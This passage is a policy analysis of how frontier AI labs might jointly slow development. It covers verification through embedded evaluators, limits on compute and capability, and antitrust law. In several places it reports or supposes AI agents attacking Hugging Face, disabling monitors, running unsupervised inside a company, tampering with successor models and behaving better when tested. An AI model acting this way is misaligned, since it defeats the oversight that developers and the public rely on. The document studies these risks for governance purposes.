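Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment was weaker than it sounded. Since its second version, the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They were critical of the change at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and partly because they would rather Anthropic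 be honest about its limits than make a promise it would not keep. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Anthropic also had trouble telling when its promises applied. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic (2026) could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high, and by the time slower laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models were available. This uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies to act, and it could also lead developers to form the different estimates that undo cooperation in the example.

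Thomas writes that OpenAI responded to the same competitive pressure by spending less time on safety tests before releasing models, though he gives no figures. Testing time is easy to cut because outsiders may not notice and the company may not have promised a set amount.

### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but he thinks his "race to the top" can counteract it. He writes that recruits tell rival companies why they chose Anthropic, and that customers and the media sometimes put similar pressure on those companies. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques once a lab has published them. In the example, such pressure raises the payoff from restraint, because a careful company gains staff and customers from careless ones.

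He acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that this company speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead.

There is good evidence that some practices spread in this way. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within a few months of its own, and some companies introduced similar filters against help with biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such safety policies. These measures cost money, but a company can adopt them without falling far behind its competitors. Anthropic found its own safeguards of this kind affordable, but doubted that it could implement the stricter ones in its old policy by itself.

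Anthropic's promise to learn from its competitors has the same limit. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so. The race to the top therefore seems much better at spreading safeguards than at slowing developers down.

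Companies have sometimes accepted delay anyway. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic later postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, though he is not a neutral judge. Companies that cared only about getting ahead would probably not have accepted these delays and losses.

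But the delays were short or partial. In early September, within weeks of the pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which brought major gains in coding and cybersecurity. Such delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research. He argued in September that a coordinated slowdown could provide that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Gan's model supports him to the extent that an equal delay for every lab leaves their chances of winning the prize unchanged. In the same model, however, a lab that secretly went faster would improve its chances at the others' expense, so a member might cheat.

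## Whether compliance with a loss-of-control agreement can be checked

A developer that could gain by secretly breaking an agreement may still keep it if its rivals would soon find out. How easily they could find out depends on what the developers promised. Suppose Halden, Mirel and Tarn, the fictional developers from the earlier examples, promised to monitor every AI agent that works on their research. An outsider could confirm the monitoring from company records. A promise to use a new model only after showing that it is safe enough would be harder to check, because researchers have no reliable test of whether a model might escape control. If the developers wanted to limit how fast their models improve, they would first have to agree on how to measure progress.

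### Promises to follow a safety practice

Safety practices are the easiest to check because they usually leave records. If Halden promises to monitor its agents, an evaluator can pick sessions at random from a list of all agent sessions and check whether the monitor was on. If Halden left 1% of sessions unmonitored, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

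This reasoning fails if Halden left the unmonitored sessions off the list. An evaluator who can search the company's systems and question its engineers is much more likely to notice the omission than one who receives a list by email. This is a large part of the case for embedding evaluators, which Amodei calls the key step in verifying any commitment to pacing.

Outside testers may also get access to a model too late. Until recently, they often saw it only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It pointed out that a misaligned model could set itself running unsupervised inside the company, or tamper with its successor,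 long before the public had access to it. Much of the danger also depends on procedures that testers can't see from the finished model alone, such as whether monitors cover every use of it and how staff respond to an alarm.

Even perfect records only show that Halden did what it promised, and a monitor that ran in every session could still miss every act of sabotage.

### Promises that a model is safe enough

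Suppose Halden's model tries to disable its monitors in one task out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of catching it. If Halden's staff then give the model a million tasks a day, it will try this in about 100 of them. A longer test would help only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in normal use, and researchers have found that models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test.

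Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and investigated the Hugging Face attack. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra also thinks companies' current claims about loss of control are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. For example, an auditor would struggle to check a statement that a company takes adequate precautions.

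Cotra would therefore have outside investigators spend less time verifying claims and more time producing evidence. They would form hypotheses about a risk and look for ways to test them, as scientists do. Apollo Research (2026), in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, preferred to have developers make specific safety claims that evaluators then try to verify or falsify. It is about to try this at OpenAI, where it will assess four claims:

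- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls.
- Strong tests and deliberate provocation do not lead them to do it.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Claims this specific partly answer Cotra's complaint, because evidence could disprove them. One recorded attempt would show that the models had tried subversion during internal use. Confirming the claims is harder, because finding no attempts in the records is reassuring only if an attempt would have left visible signs. A mistake about whether attempts can be detected would therefore undermine the rest of the assessment.

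An agreement made now could require each lab to publish claims of this kind and let outsiders test them, but it could not sensibly set a pass mark, because nobody knows what score would make a model safe enough. If Halden and its evaluator disagreed about a model, Mirel would have no accepted standard for deciding who was right.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides which information falls into those categories.

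Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but that some of the relevant information could help malicious users or competitors. The evaluators therefore see that information and report their evidence and conclusions to the public. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

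A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task and narrower access than METR has at Anthropic. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with Apollo's and Transluce's at OpenAI. Apollo's terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

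| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on site | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and some staff | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Publication | Findings, without a company veto | Two reports | One report, covering released models only |
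| What the company can have removed | Information in categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Altman had promised employee-like access in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that, and Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has not yet kept the promise, though it has plausibly met its weaker commitment under the White House accord. OpenAI may still come closer to keeping the promise, and it and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

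METR's work at OpenAI is probably closest to what Cotra wants. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and will choose its own priorities within it. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be useful, but Mirel would not learn much from it about whether OpenAI was keeping an agreement.

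Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but OpenAI bars it from publishing results about such models. This restriction matters for loss of control because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased and running in an internal test. A similar rule would have kept an assessor from publishing what it found about that model before the attack. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them, but OpenAI's rivals and the public would have to trust the committee to do so.

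The other restriction is that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo could check the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. These rules protect OpenAI from the publication of unverified remarks and let Apollo signal that information is missing without revealing it.

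Neither company's evaluator has the final say over what the public may read. At OpenAI, Transluce can appeal against a redaction to executives and then to the board committee, but not to anyone outside the organisation. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, which partly answers Karpf's question about who would pay evaluators. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

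Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The detailed terms, which came out after Gyges wrote in September, give METR better access but do not resolve the complaint about authority. If METR found a dangerous training run, it could warn people, but it would depend on Anthropic or a government to stop the run.

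### What one developer could learn about another

METR published its first results from inside Anthropic on 5 November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could tell readers that evidence had been redacted and how far its conclusions depended on that evidence.

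The assessment still corrected a misleading impression. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report in August described a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nobody outside Anthropic could have made this correction without seeing the private report.

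Some people with a claim to see the evidence could not get it. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee responsible for science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report, and Anthropic declined on 4 December. He replied the same day, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He gave the company a week to provide a copy.

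Redaction is a more basic problem for an agreement among developers. Anthropic removed the evidence to keep it from competitors, but under mutual regulation those competitors need to know whether Anthropic is complying. On similar terms, Halden's evaluator could tell Mirel that Halden had monitored all its agents. If Halden objected, the evaluator could not explain how the monitor worked or which training method had made a model misbehave. Mirel would have a verdict but might not be able to check its own models for the same fault.

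METR has already tried assessing several developers at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, asked it which non-public information could be disclosed, and then wrote a public report. This is quite close to the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed, because the same people see inside rival companies and can compare them. But each company decides which of its non-public information the others see, and a company that had broken a rule would have the most reason to refuse disclosure.

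Members of an industry body could avoid some of this by agreeing in advance on a few facts that no company may redact, such as whether it followed each rule and when it last broke one. These facts would reveal very little about how to build a better model. Sharing the underlying evidence privately would be harder. Cotra writes that people have tried to set up private sharing between labs and found it very difficult, for social and legal reasons, so competitors learn about one another's safety work mainly from what they publish.

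If rivals see a verdict without the evidence, they have to trust the evaluator. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's correction of Anthropic's wording is some evidence that these ties have not made it timid. Still, Cotra's remedy is for evaluators to publish enough evidence for other scientists to judge their work, and heavy redaction makes that much harder.

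### Defining recursive self-improvement

A limit on the rate of progress is mainly meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but a rule would have to specify how much of the work humans must still do. Suppose Halden's AI systems write 95% of its code and propose nearly all its experiments, while Halden's researchers choose which experiments to run. Halden could reasonably claim that people are in charge, but Mirel could just as reasonably disagree if those researchers approve 99 out of 100 proposals after a few seconds' thought.

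Measuring how much AI speeds up research avoids the question of who is in charge, but it requires a guess about how long the research would have taken without AI. If Halden takes six months to make an improvement and estimates that people working alone would have needed eleven and a half, AI has sped up the work by a factor of 1.92. If the estimate were twelve and a half months, the factor would be 2.08. Under a rule that research must not go twice as fast as it would without AI, a one-month difference in Halden's estimate about its own work would decide whether it had broken the agreement.

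Anthropic and METR have already had a disagreement of this kind. Anthropic reported in August that its models had not crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research and development. METR, which had read the private version of Anthropic's report and a good deal of other internal data, thought it plausible that they had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models was low, so nothing urgent depended on the answer. If an agreement had required every member to stop at that threshold, the same disagreement would have been worth a great deal of money to Anthropic's rivals.

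More access may not settle such disputes. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

A fixed waiting period, such as Anthropic's voluntary 14 days, is easier to apply because an evaluator could look for breaches in the records of who used the model and when. Someone would still have to decide what the research was meant to do. If Halden used its new model on day three to find out why an older one ignored instructions, it could call this safety research, but making models follow instructions better also improves them as products.

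### Limits on computing power

Computing power is easier to measure than human involvement, so several governments have based rules on it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

However, progress in AI depends on much more than the size of a training run. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. An agreement to stay below the old American threshold would have allowed those models. Kaplan also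 noted that public estimates of the computing power used for Claude models have usually been too high, so rivals could not have relied on them to detect a breach.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) gives an outside estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a company that kept its training runs the same size could, after two years, train a model that would have needed 36 times as much computing power with the older methods. To keep capability level, the developers would have to cut their limit on training compute by five-sixths every year.

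A company can also stay below a limit on training and still get a more capable model by using more computing power when the model runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that a model can produce better answers if it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times. A capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that works this way. Developers can also stay below the limit by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or enlarging one they already have.

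Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This suggests that limiting the total computing power a company uses for research would do more than limiting each training run, because researchers also need computing power to discover better algorithms. But evaluators would then have to track everything the company does with its chips, including work that never becomes a product.

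Evaluators would also have to look for hidden training runs. In June, Anthropic suggested a mechanism for leading labs to show that they had slowed down, but truthful records about a company's declared models cannot prove that it has no others. Evaluators could compare the capacity of a company's chips with the use it declared. Suppose Halden reports that customers used 70% of its capacity, research used 20%, and the remaining 10% was idle. A secret training run that took 5% would fit into the reported idle time, and the company could disguise a larger one as work for customers.

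Cloud companies could help check compliance, since they know how much computing capacity each developer rents. Ansari describes proposals for them to verify their customers' identities, keep records and help enforce rules. This would work less well for a developer that owns its data centres, because it would be keeping the records on itself.

### Limits on capability

Developers could instead agree to limit how much the capabilities of their best models increase each year. A single test would not be enough to measure this. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. By 2025, GPT-4.1 had reached only 90.2%, partly because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. If the annual limit had been based on MMLU, developers would have seemed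 to be slowing down when their models' scores were just approaching the highest achievable score.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids this problem by combining many tests. It statistically estimates the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model jointly, so a model can receive a score even if it has taken only some of the tests. Harder tests can then replace those that have become too easy. Anthropic has its own version, based on about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. The online reference notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* and *Epoch AI* explain that the two versions have too few tests in common to compare their scores directly. If every lab kept its own index, a limit of ten points would mean something different at each one.

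A common index would still have to be precise. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. If Halden, Mirel and Tarn agreed to halve that rate, each could gain 3.5 points every six months. But if each score could be off by two points in either direction, a company with a measured gain of 3.5 points could have made anything from no progress to slightly more than the old pace would produce. Measuring over a full year would give a clearer answer, but a company that cheated would have a year's head start.

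Halden could also keep its best model away from the testers. An embedded evaluator with access to every version saved during training could test the best one without waiting for a release. Checking a limit on capability therefore requires the same access as checking a safety practice. The perplexity score that Altman and Brockman favour has similar requirements. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's decision in November to publish how its models' perplexity had changed over time, but rivals could compare such scores only if they all used the same test text and none had trained on it.

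### Checking models while they are in use

Because much of a model's capability now comes from how people run it, an agreement might also need checks on models in use. Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms for monitoring such models, verifying what they are, and enforcing rules on them. Fifteen already have a technical basis that a major provider uses commercially. Ansari also considers how the mechanisms would fit into national regulation, agreements between countries, industry self-regulation, and rules set by cloud providers and online marketplaces.

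The figure of fifteen is less encouraging for mutual regulation than it sounds. Ansari finds that the mechanisms are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and the people using it have no more than moderate technical skill, and that none is adequate against a state with advanced capabilities. Frontier labs usually run their own models, so in an agreement among labs, the mechanisms would depend on the cooperation of the same company that might be cheating. According to Ansari, such a company could lie about which model it is running or tamper with the system that is supposed to confirm the model's identity.

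The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. The second rater thought one of the other two, people's ability to monitor a model's written reasoning, was further from ready. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI depends partly on that ability.

Countries that make an agreement can set up a shared authority to certify equipment, which Ansari notes no jurisdiction can do alone. An industry body could hire its own certifier, but its members would have to let that certifier control some of the equipment in their data centres. Otherwise, Halden could run one model while telling Mirel it was running another, and Mirel would be unable to check.

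## Whether competition law allows developers to agree

If Halden, Mirel and Tarn, the fictional developers from the earlier examples, wanted to slow down together, they would need clear terms, inspections, and penalties for cheating. But these would also be good evidence that the three competitors had agreed to hold back their products, which competition law (antitrust law in the United States) generally forbids. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026), a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, calls this "the real quagmire". Felstead thinks a joint pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, and also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

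### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts interpret the section as banning only unreasonable restraints, and they have two main ways of identifying them.

Some agreements between competitors are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. The usual examples are agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

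In either case, a company can break section 1 only if there is an agreement. If Halden delays a model because its own tests look bad, it does not break section 1, and Mirel is free to respond by delaying too. If they promise each other to wait, they have made an agreement, even if they never write it down.

A public-safety purpose is not by itself a defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not ask a court to exempt their profession.

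Safety can still help a company's case. Customers want models they can control, so labs could argue that a joint test improves their products or makes them easier to compare. But the case for pacing is that competition itself makes labs move too fast, which is much closer to the engineers' argument.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce federal competition law, and the department can bring criminal charges. State attorneys general can also sue, as can private companies and customers, who can claim three times their losses. A sympathetic president therefore could not make a joint pause legally safe just by telling federal officials not to challenge it.

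### European law

Frontier labs also sell their models in Europe, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies. It prohibits companies from making agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition within the EU. The treaty's examples include agreements that limit technical development.

An agreement is exempt if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. Joint safety research could probably meet these conditions. A pause that every leading lab joined would be less likely to meet them, especially the last.

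The European Commission has already punished companies for agreeing to hold back a technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. A court might treat an AI pause differently, because it is meant to make AI safer, whereas the carmakers' agreement made cars dirtier. But an exemption from Congress would not protect the labs from a similar case in Europe.

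### How courts would probably judge each agreement

Sharing warnings carries the least legal risk. Suppose Halden tells Mirel that one of Halden's models has learned to disable monitors, and explains how to detect this. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and find little harm to competition. The legal risk would be greater if the warning also revealed prices or a planned release date, because Mirel could then compete less hard. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that a rival with access to an unreleased model might infer such information even if nobody mentioned it.

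Common tests are probably lawful too. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, but only on models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason for that limit. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 can also give joint work on tests some protection, because it requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason.

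The antitrust risk of a shared auditor depends on what happens after the audit. If the auditor only reports whether each developer kept its own promises, a court would have little to object to. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, however, one developer must stop work when another's model fails a test, so one developer's failure reduces another's output.

Felstead thinks labs would have at least an arguable case for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and the tests left it no discretion. He compares this to sport, where teams have to agree on rules before they can offer a game. The comparison comes from a 1984 case about limits on televised college football, in which the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason but still ruled against the limits. It seems weaker for AI, because labs already build models without any such agreement.

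A joint minimum standard for release is harder to classify. If a standards body publishes a test and each lab decides for itself whether to require it, a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The legal risk is higher if the labs promise one another not to release anything that fails, and higher still if they choose a test that their smaller competitors cannot afford.

Courts have seen safety standards misused before. In 1980, manufacturers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the largest of these manufacturers was not immune from antitrust law.

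The 1993 act, as amended in 2004, also protects standards bodies, but only if their procedures are open, balance different interests and include a right of appeal. This protection covers the body but not the companies that take part. The planned Standards Authority might not qualify if its three founders controlled it, so they have a legal reason to admit some of the outsiders whose absence critics complain about.

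A limit on the pace of development is legally riskier than a release standard. A release standard lets Mirel launch a model as soon as it is safe enough, but a pace limit would make it hold back even a model that passes every test, which a court could easily regard as a limit on output. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research avoids this problem because Anthropic chose it alone. If Halden, Mirel and Tarn agreed on the same wait, they would be jointly limiting how fast their products improve.

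A joint pause carries the greatest legal risk, since its members agree to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead sees a "considerable risk" that a court would treat a formal pausing agreement as illegal per se. In his June 2026 article, he adds that a court might find a pause illegal even under the rule of reason, because of the engineers' case.

He is not certain that a court would apply the per se rule. Courts have sometimes declined to use it for unfamiliar types of agreement. A court might also be more lenient towards a monitored pause that began only after a failed test, because the danger from frontier AI is catastrophic and falls largely on people who never bought anything from the labs. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out.

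The law is also unclear on promises that depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's charter says that if a careful, safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and assist it. Felstead argues that OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to consent to the assistance, and that consent could turn the promise into an agreement to restrict output. Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did the same, which is lawful as long as it remains only Anthropic's policy. If several labs publicly accepted one another's conditions, a plaintiff could argue that they had made an agreement.

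### Notices, guidance and review letters

Labs could reduce their legal risk in several ways, and only one of these would require a new law.

| Remedy | What it offers | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of joint research under the 1993 act | Damages limited to actual losses, not three times as much | The act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products |
| Agency guidance | A statement of how the Justice Department and FTC would judge safety agreements | Private plaintiffs can still sue, and a new administration can change its mind |
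| Review letter | The Justice Department's current view of one proposed agreement | It often takes months, and the department can still sue later |
| Statutory exemption | A defence in court, including against private plaintiffs | Congress has to pass it, and European law still applies |

In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, published in 2000. The guidelines presumed that joint research was lawful if at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work. That presumption would not help an agreement that covered nearly every frontier lab, so new guidelines would need to address AI safety directly.

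The agencies have asked for public comments on a replacement, and several research groups told them to include AI safety, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Felstead wants new guidelines to explain when the rule of reason could apply to a pausing arrangement.

When a company asks for a review letter, the Justice Department can say that it does not currently intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to answer. If it declines, a lab could be worse off than before it asked, because officials would now know about the plan. Felstead thinks this may be why the labs had not asked for a letter, and he suggests that the department could encourage them to apply.

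Cybersecurity is a fairly close precedent for both guidance and legislation. Companies were once reluctant to tell competitors about cyberattacks, so in April 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Some uncertainty remained, and 20 months later the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act explicitly exempted such sharing from antitrust law.

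That act may not be a permanent solution either. ArcaMax reported that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency had helped delay a long-term renewal. An agreement that relied on an exemption could lose its protection if the exemption were not renewed.

### The Banks and Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which is modelled on the cybersecurity exemption. Banks presented the bill mainly as a way to help American companies resist Chinese espionage (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026), but its text covers much more than that.

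The bill lists six kinds of AI security risk. One is loss of control, where a system substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, contain or switch it off, including by deceiving them. Another is recursive self-improvement, where AI improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of loss of control or of certain other serious harms. The other four are theft or use of AI by hostile states, help with weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, and unauthorised access.

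Companies could share information about these risks and help one another deal with them. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training, release or use of AI if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the proposed restriction, but they would not need its approval. These permissions would cover nearly everything in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, and probably a speed limit meant to prevent dangerous self-improvement.

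To be protected, a company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that any purpose other than reducing a listed risk was insubstantial. Suppose Halden is ahead of Mirel and Tarn when all three pause. A customer could argue that Halden wanted to protect its lead. The customer might cite Amodei's remark that a coordinated slowdown could happen "without sacrificing commercial advantage", although benefiting commercially from a pause does not prove that Halden paused for that reason.

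The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop a joint delay that was likely to increase the listed risks overall, for example by letting a less careful developer overtake the others. An agreement to slow down to give workers time to adjust would get no protection, because job losses are not on the list.

The public would have trouble judging any of this, because the bill requires the department to keep companies' notices secret. Secrecy protects sensitive details about a dangerous model, but it also means a few labs could agree to delay a technology without the public seeing what they told the government. Congress could fix this fairly easily by requiring a short public summary.

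The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing of artificial intelligence* (2026). Supporters have also tried other routes. Bob Latta, one of the bill's House sponsors, proposed a similar exemption in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, before further negotiations, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

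### For and against an exemption

Amodei argues that some useful coordination needs government support, including relief from antitrust law. The article in Just Security makes the case in more detail, though its writers developed an earlier version of the proposal and advised the sponsors, so they are not neutral. They argue that researchers sometimes need to warn another lab within days, while a careful antitrust review takes much longer. Cautious company lawyers therefore tend to stop staff from contacting their counterparts at all.

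Their best example concerns distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's to copy its abilities. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. His testimony is good evidence that the law discourages some cooperation. But developers lose money when competitors copy their models, so they have a commercial reason to cooperate against distillation that they may not have for slowing down. Just Security also acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation.

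An exemption could also make agreements easier to enforce. Courts do not normally enforce illegal contracts, so if Tarn broke a pausing agreement today, Halden might be unable to collect the penalty. With an exemption, Halden would have a much better chance of collecting it.

Opponents of the exemption think the labs are asking for more than they need. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. They propose a way to structure safety talks as a temporary measure until "real leadership arrives in Washington". A critic of the exemption can therefore still support safety talks between labs, as long as they do not replace public decisions.

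Altman has said that OpenAI can start work without an exemption, and some lawyers agree that existing law allows a good deal. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that labs already have several legal routes to joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight.

Godoy reported that Ferguson, the FTC chairman, thinks the regulations AI companies want would protect them from new competitors. An exemption could also let the existing companies stop competing with each other. But Ferguson does not seem to oppose all cooperation, since as a commissioner he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

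For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked experts whether an agreement to slow down for safety should get special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance or prompt review letters would help. One pointed out that agencies can withdraw outdated guidance more easily than Congress can repeal an outdated law. The same expert worried that if safety could justify a loss of competition, many other social and economic goals might too.

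The experts' position seems right for shared warnings and common tests, because the main obstacle there is uncertainty, which guidance can reduce. Guidance would help much less with a joint pause, because if a pause violates the Sherman Act, the agencies can promise not to sue but cannot make it legal.

### What developers can do now

Competition law already allows labs to do much of the work of detecting a loss of control. They can report incidents to one another, develop common tests, admit outside evaluators and help an open standards body publish a release standard, as long as they don't discuss prices, release dates or product plans. Each lab can also decide on its own to delay a model. The legality of a shared auditor that can trigger pauses at several companies is doubtful enough that labs should ask for a review letter first.

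Binding agreements among several labs to slow down or pause together would probably require a change in law. Congress could exempt these agreements from competition law, as Banks and Schiff propose, or require developers to stop when a model reaches a dangerous threshold. Felstead calls a legal requirement the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another. A requirement would also bind a developer like Tarn that refused to join an agreement, whereas an exemption would leave it free to continue.

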